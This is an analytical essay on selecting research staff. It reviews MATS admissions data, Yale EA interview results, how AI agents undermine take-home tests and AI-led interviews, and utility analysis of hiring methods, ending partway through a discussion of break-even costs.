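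Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also went through the ordinary MATS process. Nine passed the composite stage and 14 were rejected. Streams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, nearly the same rate. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. This is circular, since the bar is a cut-off on the composite. But the eight rejected trainees whom streams ranked don't prove the composite wrong either, because Nanda himself may have ranked them after seeing their work, and nobody has compared how those who passed and those who were rejected did afterwards.

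### A judgment task and an engineering test

Some streams asked applicants in the last stage to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS describes this as a test of research taste, meaning the ability to choose good problems and plan good experiments. Among the 393 people who took it, the task had an AUC of .63 for being ranked, and the composite had .62, as MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports. Streams ranked 47% of those whom graders placed in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. (The .63 includes 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools, whose high scores and few rankings probably lowered it.)

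The two scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation (ρ), which uses people's order instead of their raw scores, was .03. Two unrelated predictors that are about equally good should do better together, and these did. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the task to the composite raised the AUC from .62 to .67, though the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from just below zero to .095. Of all the extra information MATS collected, the first half of this task added the most. The task's two halves correlated at .64, so MATS suggests using only one to save applicants' time.

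This is encouraging for research tasks, but mentors decided which tasks to use and may have relied on the results when choosing applicants. Such reliance can matter a lot, as the five-hour engineering test shows. A large stream run by researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations set the test. Of the 87 applicants who finished it, the six who got offers from the stream averaged 32 points, and the 80 it rejected after the test averaged 22. The score would predict the stream's choices very well, mainly because the stream used it to choose.

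MATS didn't help design that test, so it also provided an independent check on the composite. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only .05, with a 95% interval from −.17 to .26. This result can't distinguish a useless composite from a fairly good one, because the interval is wide and all 87 people had already passed several screens. If MATS had picked the top twentieth of its applicants strictly by composite, a correlation of .30 among all applicants would have fallen to about .12 among those picked.

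### The coding test that predicted admission but not performance

For the three cohorts before summer 2026, MATS used CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, in admissions. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared applicants' scores with admissions decisions and with mentors' evaluations of those admitted.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor evaluations | Fellows in the comparison |
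|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | .71 | −.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | .70 | −.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | .78 | +.02 | 71 |

MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. These figures offer some support for giving it less weight, but they can't justify dropping it, because MATS used the scores to decide who got in.

Like the Vanderbilt students with low GRE scores, fellows who got in despite a poor coding score needed some other strength, such as an impressive paper or a glowing reference. The resulting collider bias lowers the correlation between coding scores and performance among fellows, and can make it negative, even if coding skill makes everyone a better researcher.

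We can estimate how large the effect is at MATS. Let v be the correlation between the coding test and mentor evaluations if MATS admitted everyone. Let s be the correlation between the test and the selectors' overall judgment of applicants, and j the correlation between that judgment and mentor evaluations. If selectors admit strictly by their overall judgment, the correlation between test and evaluations among fellows is

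(v − ksj) / √((1 − ks²)(1 − kj²))

Here k depends on how selective the program is. It equals 1 − u², where u is the spread in the judgment among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If a program admits a tenth of its applicants, u is .41 and k is .83.

The AUCs for admission imply that s was somewhere between .37 and .55, if everything is bell-shaped. Take .45, and suppose that selectors' judgment has a correlation of .40 with later evaluations, about as good as a structured interview. Then:

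| Test's correlation with evaluations among all applicants | Among fellows |
|---|---|
| .30 | .18 |
| .18 | .04 |
| .10 | −.06 |
| .00 | −.18 |

If selectors had given the coding score exactly the weight it deserved, as in the second row, its correlation among all applicants would be s times j, or .18. Selectors would then have already used nearly all the information in the score, so almost no correlation would remain among the fellows. MATS should therefore expect a result close to zero from a moderately useful test that its mentors interpreted well.

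MATS's actual figures are a little lower than that. Weighted by the number of fellows, they average −.09, and with 198 fellows, chance typically moves a correlation by about .07. On these assumptions, the best estimate of the test's correlation among all applicants is about .07, and the plausible range is −.05 to .20. So the coding test probably isn't a strong predictor, and mentors may have given it too much weight, but it could still have been worth using. This depends on the assumed .40 for selectors' judgment, and a lower figure would make the test look worse.

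The separate parts of the mentor evaluations fit this explanation. Coding scores had almost no correlation with ratings of technical skill in the fellow's area (−.06, −.12 and +.08), but their correlations with ratings of how well fellows shared the program's mission were −.29, −.33 and −.14. These negative correlations could easily arise if the program admitted strong coders with less interest in AI safety than it required of weak coders. Strong coders in general might also care less about the field, and data on fellows alone can't separate the two explanations.

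In summer 2026, MATS tried advancing people on their coding scores. It sent 14 people with top coding scores to the last stage even though they had missed the cut-off on the composite score, and streams ranked five of them. MATS compares this group with the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced in the normal way, none of whom a stream ranked, and concludes that the coding route clearly added value. But those lowest scorers had an average composite of .06 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the applicants MATS rejected at that stage averaged 1.78. The lowest scorers can hardly have been borderline cases, and their scores may have been missing or wrong. A fairer comparison is with everyone in the last stage. Streams ranked 19% of them, compared with 36% (five of 14) of those who came through the coding route. The difference favors the coding route, but with only 14 people it could easily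 be luck.

### What mentor evaluations measure

Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. That would require any two of the ratings to correlate at around .5 to .6.

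MATS attributes the pattern to the halo effect, which is probably part of the explanation. But people who are good at research may also know more about their field and care more about it, so the ratings could be correlated because the qualities themselves are. Having two mentors rate the same fellow independently could help distinguish these explanations, since a halo effect particular to one mentor would not affect the other's ratings.

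Reviewers also graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentor evaluations at .23, .11 and .06 in three cohorts, and with later publications at between −.04 and .08. Weak agreement is understandable, since a plan isn't the same thing as research. But if two assessments of the same fellows in the same three months agree this little, a coding test's failure to predict one of them is only weak evidence against the test.

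MATS also used the evaluations to check whether its selection was improving. According to a comment from someone at MATS in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, acceptance fell from 33% of applicants in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentor ratings have consistently risen. But the averages in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* don't rise consistently. They are 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and MATS concludes that there was no clear jump.

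MATS's Cohort 9.0 was the first with some central review of applications. Mentors scored 40% of its fellows 8 or higher, up from 25% in Cohort 8.0. The average score rose by 0.36, which, judging by the spread of the scores, is about two and a half times the change chance would typically produce. Better selection is one possible reason, but 9.0 also had different mentors and projects. Mentors may also judge fellows against others they have known. If so, average scores would stay flat even as fellows improved, making them a poor guide to whether selection was working.

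### How much an application can explain

The summary's broadest claim is that application information explains "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentor evaluations, so MATS shouldn't over-optimize its selection. The claim is based on R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the best-fitting formula accounts for. MATS found an R² of .08 for cohort 7.0, .34 for 8.0 and .26 for 9.0, so two of the three cohorts exceed 25%.

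The samples were also small, with 57, 67 and 55 fellows. (MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55 for the same analysis.) A formula with many inputs will fit a small group fairly well by chance. The list of inputs suggests that MATS used five for cohort 7.0 and nine for each of the others. Nine columns of random numbers would on average "explain" 14% of the variation among 67 people and 17% among 55. The standard adjustment for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. All three are below 25%, but they are estimates with wide margins of error and don't set a maximum. They also apply only to people who got in, and a formula could do considerably better among all applicants.

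An R² of .25 means a correlation of .50, which is higher than the 2022 estimate for any single hiring method and enough to pick the better of two random applicants two times in three. MATS interprets the result more pessimistically, describing selection from applications as fundamentally noisy.

The same problem of fitting many inputs to few people affects the results on publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives AUCs between .72 and .78 for predicting which fellows published after the program. MATS warns that these are optimistic because it tested each formula on the people it had used to fit it, but that warning is too mild. In cohort 9.0, where 13 of 87 fellows had published, the AUC was .753. By a rough calculation, nine useless inputs would produce an AUC of about .75 in a group like that.

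MATS calls its reviewers' score for publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends keeping it. This may be right, but the evidence from these formulas is weak. MATS also looked at who gave each reference. Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization tended to get slightly better mentor evaluations, but adding this to the reviewers' scores left R² at .18. What referees write may matter more than who they are. At the University of North Carolina, referees' ratings were the only part of the application that predicted how much students published.

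### Yale's fellowship interviews

Yale Effective Altruism, a student group, reached a bolder conclusion than MATS from less data. It ran a selective fellowship that introduced students to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the group admitted about 15 people at a time. McCurdy and Woodside, who wrote up the results, began to doubt the selection process when several people who had barely got in became some of the group's most active members.

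McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by how involved each became, from dropping out of the fellowship to becoming the group's president. The rank correlations between interview scores and later involvement were −.23, .10, .01 and −.07. They concluded that they had no evidence that the applicants they admitted were more likely to get involved than those they rejected, and advised other groups with enough room to stop being selective.

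Readers raised the problem of range restriction. One compared the study with basketball, where height hardly predicts pay among NBA players, though teams are right to want tall ones. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the 22 people they interviewed in the spring cohorts, so the problem should be small there. It is smaller but not negligible, since admitting the top 15 of 22 by score removes about 30% of the spread in scores, while admitting 15 of 40, as in summer 2020, removes about 45%.

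If interviews had a correlation of .30 with involvement among everyone interviewed, we would expect a correlation of about .19 among the fellows. The four results average −.05. With about 60 fellows in total, chance typically moves such an average by about .13, so the data are evidence against a correlation as high as .30 among everyone interviewed but don't quite rule it out. They provide very little evidence about whether the interviews could identify the weakest applicants. Involvement is also different from research ability, so the result has limited relevance to hiring researchers.

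The decision to admit more people made sense anyway. Six former fellows had volunteered to lead discussions, which gave the group room for 30 fellows, and rejecting someone who might have become a leader was a real loss. Each place at MATS requires a stipend, housing and a mentor's time, so weak evidence for a screen is not reason enough for MATS to drop it.

Looking up the rejected applicants wouldn't have helped Yale much. The fellowship itself was a cause of involvement, so rejected applicants weren't a fair comparison. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three who ever became involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

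In fall 2020 the group admitted everyone it interviewed. This gave it a better way to test its interviews, because it could compare scores with later involvement across the whole range. For the following semester it planned to try a new checklist for scoring interviews, without using the results to decide whom to admit. MATS can't admit 2,200 people, but it could test its coding assessment in a similar way by giving it to one cohort's applicants and hiding the scores until mentors have submitted their evaluations.

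## How does AI change work samples and interviews?

A take-home task is useful only if the answer reflects the applicant's own ability. Applicants can now give many such tasks to an AI agent, a program that carries out long pieces of work on a computer, in which case the score partly measures the agent. If every applicant does this, the scores bunch together and the employer learns very little. If only some do, they take places from stronger applicants who worked alone.

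Suppose that 24 of the small group's 240 applicants, otherwise ordinary, use an agent whose answers score 1.5 standard deviations above the average for everyone else. The group invites the top 30 to interview. About 14 of the people who worked alone will outscore the agent, so the agent's users will take the other 16 places. If the task has a validity of .40 when everyone works alone, the 30 people invited would have performed .66 standard deviations above the average applicant had nobody used the agent, compared with .37 when some did.

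A test that bans AI may measure skills that the job no longer needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep coding agents. Someone who writes code slowly without AI may still be very good at deciding what to build and noticing when an agent's result is wrong. A test without AI is still worth giving if the same people do well with and without AI. A research group could check this by giving its own staff both versions.

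### What agents can finish in the time a test allows

MATS's coding test takes three to five hours, and Nanda asks applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, with no human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. But an applicant who checks the agent's work and sends it back for another try should do better than the agent alone.

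METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. That is more work than METR's own two-day trial for job candidates involves. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so doubling the length of a test delays the point at which models can complete it half the time by less than four months.

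Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when estimated from METR's benchmark as when estimated from OpenAI's internal data. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. But the benchmark is probably the better guide to how AI will perform on a take-home hiring test, because the two are similar. The instructions are complete, the candidate doesn't need to know the organization's code, and a grader can check the answer. An AI agent may therefore pass the test without being able to do the job.

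AI agents do worse on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MATS had already tried testing judgment instead of coding, which these results might suggest employers should do.

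MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took its research-judgment task for misusing AI tools. The flagged applicants averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the 55 people in the top category (64.4) and well above the next category (53.2). They were 6% of those who took the test, but would have made up 30% of the top category if MATS had put them there. Short written tasks may reward the fluent, well-organized analysis that language models produce easily, whereas METR's staff were looking for an evaluation they could use.

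Mentors' streams invited ten of the 24 applicants to the next step and ranked three. They would have ranked about eleven at the rate for the top category. MATS concludes that streams discounted the scores when there was evidence of misuse. That is plausible, although these applicants may also have been weaker in other ways. The result can't show how many people used AI without MATS noticing.

### Three versions of Anthropic's test

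Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) requires candidates to do take-home tests without AI unless the company says otherwise. The company made an exception for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialized chips. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's own models kept catching up with the take-home test for this role.

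Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people completed the test over a year and a half. One person in the first batch scored far above the rest, and soon after joining found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. These results are encouraging, but nobody knows how well people with low scores would have done the job.

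By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume started the second version of the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours to make scheduling easier. This version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. It stopped there, but after Hume told it what score was possible, it matched the best human result by the two-hour mark. The person who set that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

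Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted people to show what they could do with the tools they would have at work. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat what Claude achieves alone. But people spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, so a candidate trying to steer Claude would always lag behind it and might do best by just watching it work.

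Hume next tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think. Its training data probably covered similar problems, because engineers elsewhere had struggled with them. Hume finally succeeded with a set of puzzles in a tiny programming language unlike any in ordinary use. Early scores "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", which is promising but isn't evidence about later performance. Anthropic has also released stronger models since.

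Hume regretted losing the realism of the original test. In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, the test has moved from a sample of the job toward a sign of general ability. Judging by averages across jobs, this may reduce accuracy only a little, since the 2022 estimates for work samples and cognitive tests are close. But the original may have been much better than the average work sample, in which case Anthropic has lost more accuracy.

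### AI-written applications

A tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant had spent time on it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs with a price and a written proposal. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job successfully. After AI writing tools spread, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

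Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate hiring with no written signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is partly because employers who can't judge ability choose cheaper workers, who tend to be less able. A research group that pays fixed salaries would avoid this part of the effect. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, because Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and effort.

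Research employers probably have less to lose from AI-written personal statements, because these statements barely predicted performance in graduate school even before AI. Employers may still react to AI writing inconsistently. At MATS, applicants did worse if a detection program classed more of their text as AI-written, although MATS had no explicit rule against AI writing. MATS recommends a clearer policy, which would at least let applicants know how reviewers will treat such text.

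### AI as the interviewer

Employers also use AI to assess people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The firm had received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardized test score.

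According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Recruiters had predicted otherwise. All three figures are relative to everyone who applied. The AI interviews led to more hires, but about the same share of those hires stayed for 30 days as in the comparison group (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99).

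The researchers have since followed the new staff for longer, and in November 2026 Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* reported that the gain in retention lasted up to four months, with no difference in productivity. Jabarian attributes the gain to consistency. All interviewers had the same 14 topics to cover, but the AI covered more of them and its follow-up questions varied less. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* links this consistency to gathering more information relevant to hiring, which fits the evidence for structured interviews.

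Another possible explanation for the results is that recruiters' judgments were only weakly related to who would stay and work well. In that case, recruiters could make 12% more offers for almost any reason without getting noticeably worse staff. The experiment shows that AI interviews did not visibly lower the quality of hires, but it is weaker evidence that they helped recruiters tell good applicants from bad ones.

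About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI.

We can learn little about hiring for research posts from these findings. Consistency matters most when many recruiters repeat the same interview thousands of times, so a group with three interviewers who already share a set of questions has less to gain. A research interviewer also has to follow an unexpected technical answer and judge whether it makes sense. Finally, whether someone stays in a customer service job for four months is a poor measure of whether they would do good research.

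An AI interviewer may also be easier to mislead. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a study in which AI interviews changed how candidates behaved and the AI couldn't tell when they exaggerated. In research hiring, the AI could fail to detect that a candidate is overstating their part in a joint paper. Some applicants may never do the interview. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which an employer invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it.

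AI can also screen written applications, but there is only weak evidence that it does this well. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* found that its AI screen had favored 97.7% of the applicant–stream pairings that ended in a ranking, but it had also favored 91% of all the pairings examined.

### Choosing a format

The small group could keep its two-hour research task and change the conditions, or rely more on other evidence. The costs below are rough estimates for 30 candidates, except for the trial, which assumes twelve, as in the earlier example.

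| Format | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test without AI | Unaided skill | 6 staff hours in three sessions, plus travel | The job may depend on other skills |
| Test with AI allowed | Skill at directing and checking AI | Up to $18,000 for AI use | The agent alone may get a top score |
| Oral defense of submitted work | Understanding of the answer | 45 staff hours, with two interviewers | Candidates can rehearse, and fluent speakers gain |
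| One-week paid trial | Work with AI on a real project | $58,000 | One week is a small and noisy sample |

A supervised test is the cheapest way to find out what someone can do without help. It suits the skills people need to check an AI agent's work, such as noticing that a new training method was tried mostly on easier problems. Supervising by video call saves travel costs but makes it easier for candidates to hide a second device.

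If the group allows AI, it should give everyone the same tools and budget. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices. A quarter of a day at that rate costs $600 a candidate, or $18,000 for 30 candidates, and many applicants couldn't afford $600 themselves. The group should also run an agent on the task and mix its answer in with the others before grading. If the graders rank it near the top, the task needs changing. The group should repeat this check whenever a much stronger model comes out.

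In an oral defense, interviewers ask candidates to explain their written answer and then ask follow-up questions, such as what they would conclude if the new method had been tried on harder problems, or which analysis they considered and dropped. These questions should be hard for a candidate who submitted an AI agent's answer without understanding it, but not for one who used the agent well. The interviewers shouldn't know the written score, or a polished answer will raise both marks. We don't know how well oral defenses predict research performance, but they combine a structured interview with a work sample, and there is reasonable evidence for both in other jobs.

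A trial is the selection method closest to the job because the person can use AI as they would after being hired. Agents may do much of the work, so a supervisor who sees only the final report could credit the trialist with the agents' skill. It would help to see what the trialist asked the agents to do and which results the trialist rejected. A small group would probably get the best value from a task that allows AI, followed by an oral defense, with a short trial for the few candidates the group still can't decide about.

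## How much is more accurate hiring worth?

A research group can fairly easily estimate the cost of an oral defense or a week's trial. The benefit is harder to estimate, because it is the difference between the people the group hires and those it would have hired otherwise. Psychologists call the attempt to calculate this benefit "utility analysis."

Suppose a group hires ten people from 200 applicants. It now uses an unstructured interview, with a validity of .19, and is thinking of switching to a structured one, with a validity of .42.

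### From counting successes to counting money

In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables that give the share of hires who will succeed. The answer depends on the method's validity, the selection ratio, and how many applicants would succeed if hired at random. The ten hires are the top 5% of applicants, which gives these results if scores and performance are bell-shaped:

| Applicants who would succeed | Successes among hires, unstructured interview | Successes among hires, structured interview |
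|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 65% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

If nearly everyone can do the job, more accurate hiring hardly matters. But the tables count someone who barely succeeds the same as someone outstanding, and their results depend on where the employer draws the line between success and failure.

In 1965, Naylor and Shine used the average performance of the people hired, which avoided drawing a line. Let z be their average score on the predictor, in standard deviations above the average applicant. Their expected performance is r times z. If the group hires strictly by score, z is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share hired, which is about 2.06 for the top 5%. The unstructured interview therefore yields hires who perform .39 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the structured interview yields .87.

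Hubert Brogden had already shown in 1949 how to express this in money, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later subtracted the cost of testing. Their model is

gain = N × T × r × SDy × z − cost

where N is the number of people hired and T is how many years they stay. SDy is the value to the employer of a one-standard-deviation difference in performance, in dollars a year. To compare two methods, we replace r with the difference between their validities. If the ten hires stay for two years and SDy is $80,000, the structured interview is worth

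10 × 2 × .23 × $80,000 × 2.06 ≈ $758,000

more than the unstructured one, before costs. With only 20 applicants for the ten places, z would be about .80 and the same improvement would be worth about $294,000.

The estimated value of a selection method depends as much on what it is compared with as on the method itself. The structured interview would be worth $1.38 million compared with hiring at random. Hunter and Hunter cite an estimate that the US government could save $376 million over ten years by choosing computer programmers with a cognitive test, but that figure also assumes a comparison with random selection. They admit in a footnote that employers rarely if ever hire at random.

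### What a better researcher is worth

For decades employers had no practical way to estimate SDy. In the programmer study, Schmidt and colleagues (1979) used supervisors' judgments to estimate it. *Utility Analysis* (Cabrera and Raju, 2001) reproduces the instructions. Supervisors imagined a programmer who was better than 85% of colleagues and estimated the yearly value of that person's work, perhaps by considering what an outside firm would charge for it. They then did the same for programmers at the 50th and 15th percentiles. On a bell curve, the 85th and 15th percentiles are each about one standard deviation from the middle, so the average difference in value between the middle programmer and the other two is an estimate of SDy.

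A research director might put the three values at $290,000, $200,000 and $130,000 a year. The gaps are $90,000 and $70,000, which average $80,000. The wider upper gap suggests that the director doesn't think the value of research follows a bell curve.

Supervisors often give very different estimates for the same percentile. In one study, some were unwilling or unable to distinguish an average employee from one at the 85th percentile. One remedy is to average the supervisors' estimates for the middle employee, tell them the result, and ask them to use it as the starting point for estimating the other two values. This makes the estimates more alike, but they could still all be wrong.

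Another method, by Cascio and Ramos, divides an average salary among the main tasks of a job according to their importance, then multiplies each share by an employee's performance rating on that task. *Applicability of Utility Models to the Evaluation of Military Manpower and Personnel* (Matthews, Looper and Engquist, 1990) describes a comparison in which the percentile method gave estimates about 1.8 times as large as those from other methods, and nobody could tell which were closer to the truth.

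Many employers instead use a rule of thumb from Hunter and Schmidt, who concluded in 1982 that SDy is usually between 40% and 70% of the average salary. At 40%, an SDy of $80,000 implies a salary of $200,000. With the SDy of $41,600 from the earlier trial example, the structured interview would be worth about $394,000 instead of $758,000.

The evidence for the 40% figure is mixed. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter of a 1989 US National Research Council report, lists eight studies behind it. The six that covered jobs such as clerk and drill-press operator averaged only 16% of wages. The other two, on budget analysts and programmers, gave 60% and 55%, but they relied on supervisors' estimates.

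Counting what people produce is more convincing. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. A professional one standard deviation above average therefore produces about 50% more than an average colleague. The standard deviation was considerably larger in sales.

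These are percentages of output, not of salary. If an average researcher's work is worth their salary, an SDy of 48% of output is also 48% of salary. If the work is worth one and a half times the salary, SDy is 72% of salary. So 40% looks cautious for research jobs, provided that research is at least as variable as other complex work and that the average researcher's work is worth at least their salary.

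SDy must also reflect the spread among applicants, which Schmidt and Hunter say is larger than the spread among staff. A director who pictures only current colleagues may therefore set it too low.

### When half the offers fail

The group assumed that its ten top scorers would all accept. Murphy (1986), in *When Your Top Choice Turns You Down*, worked out what happens when some refuse and the employer has to move down the list. If half of the people offered a job decline, the group has to make 20 offers to fill ten places. The damage depends on who declines and on how many applicants there were. This table shows the value of switching to the structured interview, again with an SDy of $80,000:

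| Who declines | 200 applicants | 40 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $758,000 | $468,000 |
| Half, regardless of score | $646,000 | $294,000 |
| The ten top scorers | $533,000 | $119,000 |

With 200 applicants, the people ranked 11th to 20th are still very good, so the group loses between 15% and 30% of the gain. With 40 applicants, it could lose three quarters. Murphy estimated that the usual formula overstates gains by 30% to 80% in realistic conditions, and that the problem remains even if employers use a test only to screen people out.

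A research group probably falls between the last two rows, since strong applicants tend to have other offers. A more accurate method could even increase refusals, because other employers are more likely to want the people it ranks highest. In that case, a faster decision or a higher salary might be worth more than another interview.

### Taxes, time and turnover

In 1983 John Boudreau argued that the basic formula leaves out ordinary business costs. According to Cabrera and Raju, Boudreau subtracted taxes and variable costs, such as materials and bonuses, from the gain. He also discounted later gains, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now.

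Suppose half of the offers fail at random, two of the ten hires leave after a year, and the group discounts by 10% a year. The departures and discounting reduce twenty years of work to the equivalent of 15.7, and all three changes together reduce the gain from $758,000 to about $507,000. A nonprofit needs no further adjustment, but a company that loses a fifth of the gain to variable costs and pays 25% tax on the rest would keep $304,000.

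Boudreau's other correction usually raises the estimate, because employers reuse a selection method. A group that hires ten people a year for five years gets the gain five times but writes the interview questions only once.

Because the corrections are multiplied together, several modest ones can shrink an estimate greatly. Michael Sturman examined their effect in a 2000 paper. The best example is John Hunter's claim that employers who hired through the US Employment Service could gain about $80 billion by giving applicants a cognitive test. Hunter multiplied a validity of .50 by an SDy of 40% of wages and a z of 1.76 to get a gain of 35% of wages, then applied it to the $230 billion that one year's hires would earn over their time in the job.

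*Evaluation of Economic Claims* suggested .20 as a fairer figure for the improvement in validity, since employers already had some way of choosing, and 20% of wages as a fairer SDy for these jobs. It also lowered z to 1.40, roughly the value for hiring one applicant in five. These changes cut the gain to 5.6% of wages, or $13 billion, and discounting reduced it to about $10.75 billion. If nine in ten applicants would eventually find work somewhere, z would be only .20 and the gain about $1.5 billion. The paper warned that putting such guesses in dollars "lends a false precision to the analysis".

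### Why managers don't believe the figures

In *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, Latham and Whyte (1994) tested whether dollar estimates help persuade managers to adopt a valid selection method. Among 143 experienced managers, those who saw a utility analysis were less likely to support the method, even though the analysis showed a substantial net benefit.

In *The Futility of Utility Analysis Revisited*, Whyte and Latham (1997) tried again with 41 managers and an expert who explained the analysis and answered questions, but support still fell. The expert, Steven Cronshaw, later suggested that the managers had felt they were hearing a sales pitch.

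Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, ran two studies with 145 and 186 people and failed to replicate the drop in support. Presenting the figures more clearly had a low to moderate positive effect. In *Utility analysis: do estimates and format matter?*, 185 managers were indifferent to the size of the dollar estimate. It seems that these figures rarely persuade anyone, but don't reliably put people off either.

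Few employers use utility analysis. König, Bösch and colleagues surveyed 104 Swiss managers for *Human resource managers' attitudes towards utility analysis* (2013), and only nine had ever done one. The strongest predictor of managers' attitude to the method was whether they found the results plausible. How complex they thought it was made no clear difference.

The managers have a point. An estimate of $758,000 for a better set of interview questions sounds absurd, and they can't check it. Even if every input is right, chance would typically move the total value of these ten hires by about $470,000 in either direction, so the group could switch to structured interviews and see its next cohort do worse. And if the group is among the one in ten employers whose structured interviews predict no better than an average unstructured one, it would get nothing for its money.

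### Putting a price on research

A nonprofit may not be able to choose an SDy at all, because a paper that changes how other researchers test AI systems may earn the nonprofit no money. Matthews and colleagues raised the same problem for the US Air Force, where the supervisor of a security police squadron would struggle to say what a good officer is worth in dollars.

*Rethinking utility analysis* suggests that employers may not need to translate the benefits into money. One alternative is Schmidt and Hunter's version of the formula, which uses percentages. If we replace SDy with the 48% for complex jobs, the structured interview raises the average hire's output by .23 × 48% × 2.06, or about 23% of what an average researcher produces. For ten hires, the total gain equals the output of about 2.3 average researchers.

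The group can then value the better interview by what it would pay for 2.3 more average researchers. If each costs $150,000 a year including overheads, and the group would hire them at that price, the better interview is worth at least $680,000 over two years, before any corrections. This still assumes that research output adds up across people, so that several ordinary projects can replace one excellent one, which many researchers would dispute.

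A nonprofit also has to decide whose gain to count. When one employer gets better at choosing, it usually hires people who would otherwise have worked somewhere else. A company can ignore the other employers' loss, but a nonprofit that wants its whole field to make progress can't. Suppose it hires a stronger researcher whom a similar group would have hired, and that group takes the weaker one instead. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $80,000 a year at the nonprofit and $50,000 at the other group, the field gains only $30,000 a year for each standard deviation between the two researchers. If it is worth the same at both, the field gains nothing. The field gains more when accurate selection brings in able people from outside it.

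### How many hours to spend on each applicant

Because SDy is so uncertain, *"Cost-Benefit" Analysis Applied to Personnel/Human Resource Management Decisions* (Boudreau, 1990) recommends finding its break-even value, at which a program's benefits just cover its costs. An employer can then judge whether the true SDy is probably above or below that value, which is easier than estimating SDy exactly.

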